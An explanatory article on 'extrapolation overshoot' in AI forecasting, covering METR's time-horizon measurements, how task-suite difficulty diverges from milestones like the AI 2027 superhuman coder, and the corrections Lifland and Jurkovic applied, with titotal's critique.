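# Extrapolation overshoot: when a trend from one task suite passes a capability milestone on some dimensions before others

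## Task suites, time horizons and capability milestones

Extrapolation overshoot is an error in AI forecasting. Forecasters often fit a trend to the results of successive AI systems on one collection of test tasks, then extend it to estimate when AI will reach some capability, such as the ability to do all the programming at an AI company. But the test tasks differ from the work that capability involves in more ways than the one the trend tracks, such as length. By the time the trend reaches tasks as long as the capability requires, those tasks may be harder than necessary in some other respect, which makes the forecast date too late. This is the error called overshoot. The tasks may also be too easy in some respect, which makes the date too early, and a single forecast can contain both errors.

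A *task suite* is a collection of test tasks, and a *milestone* is a capability level whose arrival date people try to estimate. The suite that matters most here comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI systems. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes that judgement and rejects it, mainly because he finds the tasks unrealistic.

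### From task times to a time horizon

METR grades the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks from three sources. Of these, 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. One of the shortest tasks is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one of just under an hour is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. Eight-hour tasks are worthwhile software projects, such as rewriting parts of a tool for testing trading strategies to use graphics processors, so that it runs 30 times as fast.

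RE-Bench adds seven machine-learning engineering problems, each eight hours long. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the coder forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, gives writing training scripts and speeding up model code as examples of the work RE-Bench represents. The remaining 66 tasks, called SWAA (Software Atomic Actions), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds. In one, the system picks out which of four files is a shell script. Kwa and colleagues wrote these so that they had tasks short enough to measure models from before 2023.

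The people who set the times were professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts only. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. Twenty-one HCAST tasks had no human timings, so the researchers estimated their lengths.

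AI systems then try the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues ran each system about eight times per task, inside a program that gives it tools and manages its steps, and automatic scoring turned each run into a success or a failure. (RE-Bench problems have a continuous score, so there a run counts as a success if it matches the average of people who worked for seven to nine hours.) Success rates fall as tasks get longer. To reduce this pattern to one number, Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve for each system, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

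p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are fitted for each system. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time. This length is the *50% time horizon*, or just "time horizon" when no percentage is given. The parameter β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

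The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes 80%. In the 2025 data it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. With that steepness, the curve would cross 99% at a length 100 to 400 times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% figure. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it posts new measurements, explains that estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks or a different choice of method could swing the result.

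In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against the date its developer announced it, and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the horizon doubles in a constant amount of calendar time, called the *doubling time*. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a factor of about 3,300, or between eleven and twelve doublings.

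Time horizons have grown faster among later models. Models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimated growth rate rose. The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

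A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, not the AI system's running time, which is usually several times shorter. It also does not mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Since these tasks are of similar length, something else must separate the ones GPT-5 always solves from the ones it never does. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in how hard they are for models, so a selection that happens to be easy or hard shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any one model's horizon.

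### One extrapolation, and the current readings

Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 160 hours, about a month of work, would take 3.3 doublings. That would take a little over 13 months if the doubling time is four months, or nearly 23 months if it is the 207 days of the original fit.

The starting value affects the forecast date less than one might expect. If the system's time horizon were really 8 hours, the date would be one doubling later, or four months. Likewise, a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten about the task length a milestone requires will be wrong about the date by 13 months. Exponential growth limits how much these errors shift the date, which is partly why forecasters are willing to work with such rough measurements.

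The measurements are rough, and METR's task suite of early 2026 could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR warned of this limit in May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the model's reading as roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of the reliable range. Fitting a curve to find the point of 50% success requires tasks on both sides of it, some that the model solves and some that it fails, and the original suite had seven eight-hour RE-Bench problems and nothing longer than 30 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same problem with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, which METR estimated at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15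 months of progress at four months per doubling.

Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the ceiling exists only because METR requires just 50% success. At 80% or 95%, he argued, the suite still contains plenty of tasks that the model cannot do reliably. He is right about the suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the 80% version of the chart as putting Mythos Preview at about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks. But this does not help a forecaster who has tied a milestone to the 50% line.

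On November 20, 2026, METR published a new round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, on which the models do worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months.

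A 160-hour work month is two doublings from a 40-hour work week, which would take a little over seven months at that pace and end some time in 2027. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extended their own trend line and projected a 167-hour horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Most of the difference comes from the faster doubling since then. The interval around Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, so "a week" is best taken as a round number, but a twofold error in it would move the date by less than four months.

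### What a milestone consists of

A time horizon summarizes performance on one task suite as a single number, but reaching a milestone usually requires meeting several conditions at once.

The "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027* is a good example because the forecasters wrote down its conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic describe it as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. Under the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers. Each copy would, on average, finish the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, including tasks in any researcher's specialty. A company with 500 research engineers could therefore run 15,000 agents, each doing in 80 minutes what takes the best engineer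 a 40-hour week. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing, although Lifland and Jurkovic expect the first such system to be at least as good at that as the median researcher at a leading company.

A time horizon measures task length, so if the coding tasks at the company take up to a month, one can ask when the trend reaches a month. It also reflects reliability, since one can follow the trend for 80% success instead of 50%. The short definition covers "any" coding task but doesn't specify a success rate, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to pick one. They chose 80%, which gave them a starting point of only 15 minutes in March 2025.

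A forecaster has to convert between a month on METR's chart and a month of the *best* engineer's time before comparing them, because METR's times come from people who are skilled but new to the task. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An engineer who knows the project can be much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors work on a small set of real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. Nobody has shown that this ratio holds for long projects, but if it did, a task of 160 hours on METR's scale, about a month of work, would take an insider 9 to 32 hours.

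A time horizon doesn't measure speed or cost, so a system could succeed at month-long tasks and still be too slow or too expensive to count as a superhuman coder. Using data from METR's 2025 runs, Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that AI systems were about five times as fast as people on average, and about 30 times cheaper on the median task but only five to ten times cheaper on average. They therefore separately estimated how long it would take to get from there to 30 times faster and cheaper.

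The superhuman coder milestone is relatively close to METR's suite in the kind of work involved, because both are about software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and the operation of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An extrapolation from its suite to a milestone like "can do most office jobs" would have to account for these differences.

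Even within software the match is loose. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Work at an AI company draws on a large body of existing code and on earlier conversations, and often nobody has written a test that settles whether the job is done. Kwa and colleagues list differences between their tasks and real work, including that no task involves other autonomous agents and few require economical use of a limited resource, and Witkin quotes these against them. But the superhuman coder is defined as one of very many agents sharing a twentieth of the company's computers.

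When a forecaster extends METR's line to 160 hours, the line gives only how long the tasks at that point would take a skilled person with little context. The forecaster has to imagine how much code they would involve and whether the worker would have tests to run along the way, by asking what an HCAST task would look like if it were twenty times as long as the eight-hour ones. The superhuman coder's tasks, however, are the daily work of an AI company's engineers, with whatever code and feedback that work has.

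## What overshoot means and which way it moves a forecast

A 160-hour task on METR's extended trend line and a 160-hour task at an AI company take a skilled person equally long, but one may be much harder than the other for an AI system. Length explains only part of a task's difficulty for these systems, as GPT-5's mixed record on tasks of similar length showed. The remaining difficulty is partly shared between models. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to do better or worse than length predicted on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.38.

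### The suite's path and the milestone's point

A *dimension of difficulty* is a property that makes a task harder, such as its length, the size of the code, or a lack of feedback during the work. In a task suite these properties tend to rise together. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's longer-running tasks, those from HCAST and RE-Bench, for *messiness*, meaning features of real work that clean test tasks lack. The 16 features they used include mistakes that the worker can't undo and having no supplied way to check an answer partway through. Longer HCAST tasks had more of these features, and very few short ones had many.

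Longer tasks in the suite also involve more code. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, the worker in an eight-hour task changes about 250 lines of code in files that total about 500 lines. Their rough analysis suggested that both numbers grow in proportion to task length.

As task length L grows, the suite's tasks also involve more code and less feedback, so the suite traces a path through the difficulty dimensions. The path's position on dimension j is d_j(L), the typical difficulty on that dimension of the suite's tasks of length L. A milestone is a single point, defined by a length L* and a required level m_j on each of the other dimensions. The forecaster follows the path to L* and compares d_j(L*) with m_j on each of those dimensions.

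- **Overshoot** on dimension j means d_j(L*) > m_j. The suite's tasks of that length are harder than the milestone requires.
- **Shortfall** on dimension j means d_j(L*) < m_j. The suite's tasks of that length are easier than the milestone requires.

A 160-hour task is twenty times as long as an eight-hour one, so if code size grew in proportion, it would involve 5,000 changed lines in files totaling 10,000. Lifland and Jurkovic use figures twice as large. The suite overshoots on code size if the milestone consists of month-long projects that change only 1,000 lines in a few small files, and falls short if those projects require working across a million lines of existing code.

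On some dimensions the path hardly rises. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, and that the environment typically changes only when the AI system acts on it. Making such tasks longer doesn't by itself make them less forgiving. If a milestone requires work in an unforgiving, changing environment, there would therefore probably be a shortfall on those dimensions however far the forecaster extends the line.

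Overshoot makes the trend's forecast date too late. On the day the trend reaches L*, the best system succeeds half the time at the suite's tasks of that length. If the milestone's tasks are easier on one dimension and equal on the rest, the same system succeeds at them more than half the time, so an earlier system must already have reached one half. A shortfall makes the forecast date too early, because the best system on that day still fails at more than half of the milestone's tasks.

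When a forecast contains both overshoots and shortfalls, we can't tell the direction of the total error without estimating their sizes. Counting the dimensions isn't enough, because one large shortfall can outweigh several small overshoots.

In their 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used "overshoot" to mean that the suite's tasks would become harder than their milestone. The word can easily be misread as describing the opposite case, in which AI systems reach month-long tasks on the chart but still cope badly without feedback. That case is a shortfall, because the suite's month-long tasks supply more feedback than the real ones do.

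### Does success fall as difficulty rises?

The argument about direction assumes that a system's chance of success falls when one difficulty rises and the others stay fixed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, make this assumption for length when they reanalyze METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They need it to define a time horizon, because if the chance of success fell with length and then rose again, a system could cross 50% at several lengths.

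Even for length, the assumption only just holds in places. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI systems from the pattern of successes and failures. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

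The evidence on messiness mostly supports the assumption. Kwa and colleagues found that, after controlling for task length, each additional messy feature was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. But they chose features they expected would be hard for the models of the time, so the relationship may be weaker for later models.

Kwa and colleagues also found an opposite case, in which a model did better on a messier version of a task. The original HCAST task asks for a fact from a report stored somewhere in a set of folders. They made it messier by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names, and removing the report's name from the question. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly those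 words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed, whereas it searched more widely when the question didn't include the name.

This example covers one task and one model, and the trouble came from a quirk of wording. Still, a forecaster who judges overshoot by what would make the work harder for a person can get its sign wrong, so the levels d_j and m_j have to measure difficulty for AI systems.

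The path is also guesswork beyond the suite's longest tasks, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect the relation between human time and difficulty for AI to stay the same for longer tasks. It could flatten again or become unusually steep.

METR (2026) raises the same problem in a note on the limits of time horizons. It asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or could do that person's job entirely alone. METR says there is "no right answer", because none of its tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human.

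Suppose the milestone is a three-year project with a manager's feedback. A forecaster who pictures the suite's three-year tasks as solitary work will conclude that the trend overshoots the milestone on feedback, while one who pictures them as work with a manager will find no overshoot there. The two could agree on every measurement and on the milestone, yet correct the forecast date differently.

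### An invented example in months

Suppose the best system has a time horizon of 4 hours, the milestone requires 128 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. Going from 4 to 128 hours takes five doublings, so the trend puts the milestone 20 months away.

Now suppose the milestone's tasks come with better feedback than the suite's 128-hour tasks, and the difference is worth two doublings. A system with a 32-hour horizon on the suite would then succeed half the time at the milestone's 128-hour tasks. The trend only has to reach 32 hours, which takes three doublings, or 12 months. If the milestone's feedback is worse by the same amount, the system needs a 512-hour horizon on the suite, which takes seven doublings, or 28 months.

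With several dimensions, the months to the milestone are

T × (log₂(L*/h) − o + s)

where T is the doubling time, h the current horizon, o the total overshoot and s the total shortfall, both in doublings. If feedback gives an overshoot of two doublings and code size a shortfall of one, the answer is 16 months. If the forecaster knows only that o and s each lie somewhere between zero and three doublings, it could be anything from 8 to 32 months.

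The formula simplifies by adding the corrections together. A lack of unit tests probably matters more in a million-line codebase than in a short script, so the two difficulties together could require a larger correction than the sum of their separate ones. The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's own tasks contradicts this.

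A forecaster can instead correct for overshoot by using a shorter doubling time. Covering all five doublings in 12 months requires a doubling time of 12/5, or 2.4 months. Lifland and Jurkovic make their correction this way.

Both versions give the same date, but the second is easier to misuse later. Its 2.4-month doubling time applies to an imaginary suite whose 128-hour tasks match the milestone exactly. After eight months of progress at the expected pace, the horizon is 16 hours on the real suite and about 40 hours on the imaginary one. Going from 40 hours to 128 at 2.4 months per doubling takes another four months, so the milestone still arrives in month 12. But someone who applies the 2.4-month doubling time to the published 16-hour horizon will expect to wait another 7.2 months, which pushes the forecast back by more than three months even though progress is on schedule.

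### When every condition must hold

In the example, better feedback makes up for greater length. That is reasonable for two difficulties within one task, since both affect the chance of finishing it. Other conditions don't trade off this way. For example, a system too expensive to count as a superhuman coder doesn't become one by handling poor feedback well. When a milestone requires several conditions at once, and each stays met once it is first met, the milestone arrives when the last condition is met.

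This limits how far a correction for overshoot can move the milestone date. Suppose that systems will become cheap enough in month 18. Correcting for easier feedback moves the date for the tasks from month 20 to month 12, but the milestone moves only to month 18 because it also requires systems to be cheap enough. Correcting for harder feedback moves both the task date and the milestone from month 20 to month 28, since systems will already be cheap enough by then.

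The same rule applies to probabilities. Suppose a milestone has three independent conditions, and a forecaster gives each a 50% chance of being met by the end of 2030. The chance that all three are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. For the milestone to have a 50% chance, each condition would need a probability of about 79%.

Assuming independence is too pessimistic, since a better model usually helps with several conditions at once. A joint normal model can allow for this. In it, each date (on a suitable scale) follows a bell curve, and early dates for one condition tend to go with early dates for the others. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled gap sizes from such a model, with a correlation of 0.7, and then added the gaps in sequence.

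With the same correlation between each pair of dates, the chance that any two conditions are in place by their shared median year is

q = 1/4 + arcsin(0.7)/(2π) ≈ 37%

The chance that all three conditions are early, p, follows from symmetry. The year is the median for each condition, so all three being late is as likely as all three being early, and the chance that at least one is early is 1 − p. That chance also equals the sum of the single probabilities (1/2 each), minus the pair probabilities (q each), plus the triple probability p, which gives 3/2 − 3q + p. Setting the two expressions equal gives p = (3q − 1/2)/2, or about 31%.

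That is two and a half times the figure for independent conditions, but still well below 50%. The chance of reaching the milestone by that year is 50% only if the three dates are perfectly correlated. So a forecaster who finds the same median date for every condition and reports it as the milestone's median will usually be too early, even with no shortfall on any dimension.

### Saturation, training on the test and changes of slope

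A suite is saturated when the leading systems solve nearly all of its tasks. The immediate effect is a less certain estimate of the current horizon, as with the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

Adding longer tasks in the same style as a suite's existing ones can fix saturation but not overshoot. If METR added a hundred such tasks of 100 to 500 hours, the horizon would become measurable again. But if the suite's long tasks give less feedback than the milestone does, the new ones will too, and the forecast will need the same correction as before.

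Training on the test is a different problem, in which developers train a system on the suite's tasks or on close copies, and its score rises more than its ability. Small suites are especially vulnerable to this. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons moved from one to four hours in 2025, a range that contained only 14 of the suite's tasks. Learning the solutions to a few of them could visibly shift the trend.

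Fresh, unpublished tasks that match the old ones in length, code size and feedback can help distinguish overshoot from training on the test. A system that has trained on the old tasks will do worse on the new ones, whereas overshoot predicts no difference, because both sets lie on the same path. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own code, which allow a rough version of this check because the models could not have seen them in training. Three models' success rates were roughly what one would expect from the contractors' times. But there were only five issues, too few to exclude a moderate effect, and METR had not matched them to the suite's tasks on other dimensions.

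This check would miss a subtler version. METR notes that developers can train on any task a program can grade, so models may be unusually good at such tasks in general, including ones they have never seen. If the milestone includes work that no program can grade, models with this advantage would do worse on that work than their scores on gradable tasks suggest.

A change in slope is a change in the doubling time. Unlike overshoot, it can make a forecast about the suite alone wrong, such as a forecast of when the horizon on these tasks will reach 128 hours. Overshoot can't affect that forecast because the milestone isn't part of it. If the doubling time in the invented example rises from four months to six, the horizon reaches 128 hours after 30 months instead of 20.

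Over a long extrapolation, an error in the slope usually shifts the forecast more than an error in the starting horizon. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the trend reaches a one-month horizon about 4.8 years after the release of o1. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, but making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years. An overshoot or shortfall of a fixed number of doublings acts like a change in o1's horizon, so it shifts the date by the same amount however distant the milestone is. The slope still determines the size of that shift in months. An overshoot of two doublings brings the date forward by eight months if the horizon doubles every four months, and by a year if it doubles every six.

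## The two corrections in the AI 2027 coder forecast

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic published a superhuman coder forecast with the forecasting company FutureSearch. It corrects for both overshoot and shortfall. They shortened METR's doubling time, partly because they expected the long tasks in METR's suite to be harder than their milestone. Lifland also set the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need on the suite at twenty times what he thought it would need on real work.

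These corrections don't contradict each other, because they apply to different milestones. The report has two models of when the superhuman coder will arrive. The "benchmarks and gaps" model passes through intermediate milestones, and the shorter doubling time applies to an early one, month-long software projects with tests supplied. The "time horizon extension" model follows METR's trend all the way to the superhuman coder. If month-long tasks on METR's suite give the worker less feedback than the projects with tests, but more than real work at an AI company, the trend overshoots the early milestone and falls short of the superhuman coder.

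### A month of work with tests supplied

The benchmarks and gaps model starts from the day AI systems saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as an average score of 1.5 on five of the seven problems, which they thought was about what the best person could achieve with eight hours for each. The model then follows the time horizon up to its next milestone, when an AI system can complete a wide variety of AI research software projects that take people about a month. The projects involve changing up to 10,000 lines of code in files totaling up to 20,000 lines. The system must succeed 80% of the time, at the same cost and speed as a person. It gets clear instructions and unit tests, which check whether pieces of the code work as intended.

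Real projects often come without such tests, so the model includes a later stage that adds time for AI systems to become able to work without them. If the month-long tasks on METR's suite offer little feedback, the time the trend takes to reach them already includes some of this added time. Adding the later stage in full would then count that time twice, so overshoot on feedback would distort the forecast.

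Lifland and Jurkovic describe the overshoot on feedback as a guess and don't measure it. They add that the suite might overshoot on other variables too, but they don't name any. Kwa and colleagues found that longer tasks in the suite tend to be messier, which gives the guess about feedback some support.

RE-Bench is evidence against an overshoot on feedback. Its problems come with a scoring function that the worker can run at any time. FutureSearch's forecasters point out that AI agents ran it 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. The shorter doubling time is meant for a hypothetical suite whose tasks all start out like RE-Bench's and get longer. If the longer tasks still came with a score on demand, there might be no overshoot on feedback.

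Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that later AI systems also made especially fast progress on long projects that are easy to check.

### Shortening the doubling time

Lifland and Jurkovic give most of their estimates as the 80% interval of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends. For the doubling time on METR's suite in March 2025, they gave an interval of 2.5 to 9 months, which has a median of √(2.5 × 9), or about 4.7 months. They based this interval on METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, 3.5 months for models since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of programming tasks. For the stage from RE-Bench saturation to month-long projects, they changed the interval to 0.5 to 18 months, which has a median of 3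 months.

The effect on the date depends on how many doublings this stage takes. Lifland guessed that a system saturating RE-Bench would succeed at eight-hour tasks 60% of the time. METR's 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as its 50% horizons, so he reasoned that requiring 80% success instead of 60% would shorten the horizon by a factor of about 3.5, to roughly 2.5 hours. His interval for that horizon is 0.5 to 15 hours, with a median of 2.7 hours. The interval for the required horizon is 8 to 1,000 hours, with a median of 89 hours, which is closer to two weeks of work than to a month.

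log₂(89 / 2.7) ≈ 5 doublings

5 × 4.7 months ≈ 24 months

5 × 3 months = 15 months

The shorter doubling time therefore brings the milestone forward by about nine months. (The report's text starts the interval for the required horizon at 4 hours, while its table starts it at 8. Using 4 would lower the median to 63 hours and the saving to about eight months.)

Lifland and Jurkovic's simulation gave somewhat longer medians for this stage: 18 months with Lifland's inputs and 16 with Jurkovic's. FutureSearch's forecasters estimated 12.7 months. A simulation that draws from whole distributions needn't match a calculation from their medians. But accelerating growth can't explain the higher simulated figures, since it would shorten the stage from 15 months to about 12. The discrepancy of three months is small compared with the 80% interval for Lifland's inputs, which runs from 2 to 144 months. All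 these figures are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The calendar time is shorter because the model assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research.

Overshoot is one of three reasons Lifland and Jurkovic give for changing the interval. They also thought growth might have accelerated by the time AI systems saturated RE-Bench, which lowers the estimate and makes it less certain. The third reason is that RE-Bench is a small part of METR's suite, so a suite that started from RE-Bench alone might behave differently, which adds uncertainty in both directions. They combined the three reasons intuitively and didn't give a separate figure for overshoot.

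The share of the nine months that overshoot could explain depends on whether growth was already accelerating. In the forecast's accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Going from the forecast's 15-minute starting horizon to 2.7 hours takes about 3.5 doublings, which would shorten the doubling time from 4.7 to 3.3 months before the stage begins. That would leave only about a month and a half for overshoot to explain.

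If the doubling time is constant, acceleration explains none of the cut, and overshoot would have to explain nearly all of it. Nine months is just under two doublings at the original pace, so an overshoot of that size would mean that the suite's 25-hour tasks are as hard for AI systems as 89-hour projects with tests supplied. That could be true, but nobody could infer it from METR's data.

### The check on code size

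Lifland and Jurkovic tried to check for overshoot on code size. They scaled up the suite's eight-hour tasks in proportion to their length and concluded that its month-long tasks would involve about 10,000 changed lines in files totaling 20,000 lines. Those figures match the limits in their milestone, so they found no overshoot.

But 20 times the forecast's own figures for eight-hour tasks is only half the size the milestone allows. That size is "a maximum of 10,000 lines", so the two may still match if the milestone's typical projects are well below the maximum.

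If typical projects are close to the maximum, the trend falls short by a factor of two. Under proportional growth, that factor equals one doubling of the time horizon, which takes three to five months. The true shortfall is probably smaller, since larger codebases should be easier to master when nothing else about the task gets harder. Lifland halved a similar estimate elsewhere in the report for this reason. Halving this one leaves a shortfall of about two months, which would offset part of any overshoot on feedback.

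### From six months of real work to ten years on the suite

For the time horizon extension model, Lifland needed to estimate the horizon at which an AI system would count as a superhuman coder. He first estimated it for real coding work, measuring task length by how long the best people would take under strong incentives. His median was six months, with an 80% interval from one week to 12 years. He reasoned that an AI system that could do six-month tasks fairly consistently should be able to automate large coding projects, and that a horizon of less than a week was very unlikely to be enough.

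He then converted this into a requirement on METR's suite, extended to much longer tasks and timed in METR's usual way. The median became ten years, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years.

One reason for the increase is that even very long tasks in METR's style would leave out difficulties of real work. Lifland guessed that the most important of these was poor feedback. The other reason is that METR's human times are too long for this purpose, because the people who set them were new to the code and not always experts in the task, let alone the best in the world. Machine learning is the specialty that matters most at an AI company, but METR notes that the contractors who attempted its machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks had less experience than those who attempted its software tasks.

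Lifland also knew how much slower contractors had been than the maintainers of METR's code, but he expected familiarity to matter less for long tasks, since a newcomer would have time to learn the code. He mentioned that some of METR's scoring is unrealistically strict, which is a reason to lower the requirement. So he allowed for some overshoot in this model too, but judged that the reasons for raising the requirement outweighed it.

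The forecast counts only working time, at 2,000 hours a year, so six months is 1,000 hours and ten years is 20,000. Ten years is therefore 20 times the six-month requirement on real work, and the correction adds log₂(20), or about 4.3, doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic use a rounded 4.5 months per doubling in this model, so the correction delays the superhuman coder by about 19 months.

Perhaps only half of this reflects difficulties that METR's tasks leave out. In a later discussion of the benchmarks and gaps model, the AI Futures Project estimated that horizons are perhaps five times longer when measured with METR's human times than with those of top experts. If the same factor applies here, 2.3 of the 4.3 doublings convert between these two measures of human time, and the other two, worth about nine months, account for the missing difficulties. The benchmarks and gaps model doesn't need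 this conversion because it uses top experts' time at both the start and the end of the climb.

The correction also makes the forecast less certain. Lifland's interval for real work spans a little over nine doublings, or about three and a half years at a constant pace. His interval for METR's suite spans almost 14, or more than five years. He defended that interval's upper end, 1,200 years, by arguing that the differences between METR's tasks and the real world, or between METR's contractors and the people a superhuman coder has to match, could be very large.

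The choice of an 80% success rate involved similar judgments. An AI system with the same skills as METR's contractors would succeed less than half the time on METR's tasks under Lifland's rules, which require it to be at least as fast and cheap as a person. One reason is that METR calculates task lengths only from successful attempts, which shortens the estimates. But AI systems in 2025 had much more uneven skills than people, so Lifland thought they might need a success rate above 90% to replace a whole programming staff. He expected the first superhuman coders to be less uneven than the 2025 systems and settled on 80%. If he had chosen 50%, the starting horizon would have been about five times longer, and the same requirement would have been 2.3 doublings, or ten months, closer.

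### Jurkovic's lower requirement

Jurkovic put the required horizon on METR's suite at only a month and a half, with an interval from 16 hours to two working years. One reason was that the people METR timed had a horizon of only about 90 minutes. Jurkovic thought AI systems might outperform people at many coding tasks once they reached the same level. Jurkovic also expected systems with a one-month horizon on METR's measure to automate large parts of AI research with a little help from human colleagues. Ten years seemed to Jurkovic a sensible upper bound for the length of the tasks a superhuman coder would have to do.

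These reasons support a lower requirement than Lifland's, but they don't fully establish that a system meeting it would be a superhuman coder as defined. The 90-minute horizon is that of contractors who were new to the tasks, while a superhuman coder has to match a company's best engineer. And a system that automates large parts of the research with some human help still can't do every coding task that engineer does.

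Lifland's requirement is about 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, this difference alone would separate their forecasts by 28 months. Yet in the original version of the model, both had a median in 2027. Their forecasts differed more at the late end, with Lifland's 80% interval running to 2039 and Jurkovic's to 2033.

Part of the explanation is that neither assumed constant growth in every simulation. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to the accelerating trend, and 10% to a slowing one, in which each doubling takes 10% more time than the last. The size of both corrections depends on which case is true. Using the median estimates, and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing AI research, they come to:

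| Growth of the time horizon | Time saved by the shorter doubling time | Time added by the ten-year requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 9 months | 19 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 7 months | 5 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 11 months | 72 months |

The shorter doubling time affects only five doublings, so acceleration or slowing has little chance to build up. The ten-year requirement adds 4.3 doublings after the first 12, when a doubling takes just over a month if growth is accelerating and 14 months if it is slowing. An error of a factor of 20 in the shortfall therefore moves the forecast by only five months for someone confident of acceleration, but by six years for someone who expects growth to slow.

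### Titotal's objections to the shorter doubling time

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of both models. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published that December, answers the objections one by one. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most consequential mistake was a programming error in modeling how AI progress speeds up AI research. Fixing it delayed the median of the time horizon extension model by nine months, but the error was unrelated to either correction.

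Titotal's main objection to the shorter doubling time is that the model applies it in every case, including those without acceleration. If the doubling time is constant, it should still be 4.7 months when AI systems saturate RE-Bench, but the model drops it to 3 months at that point and holds it there. The acceleration argument supports this drop only if the trend is accelerating.

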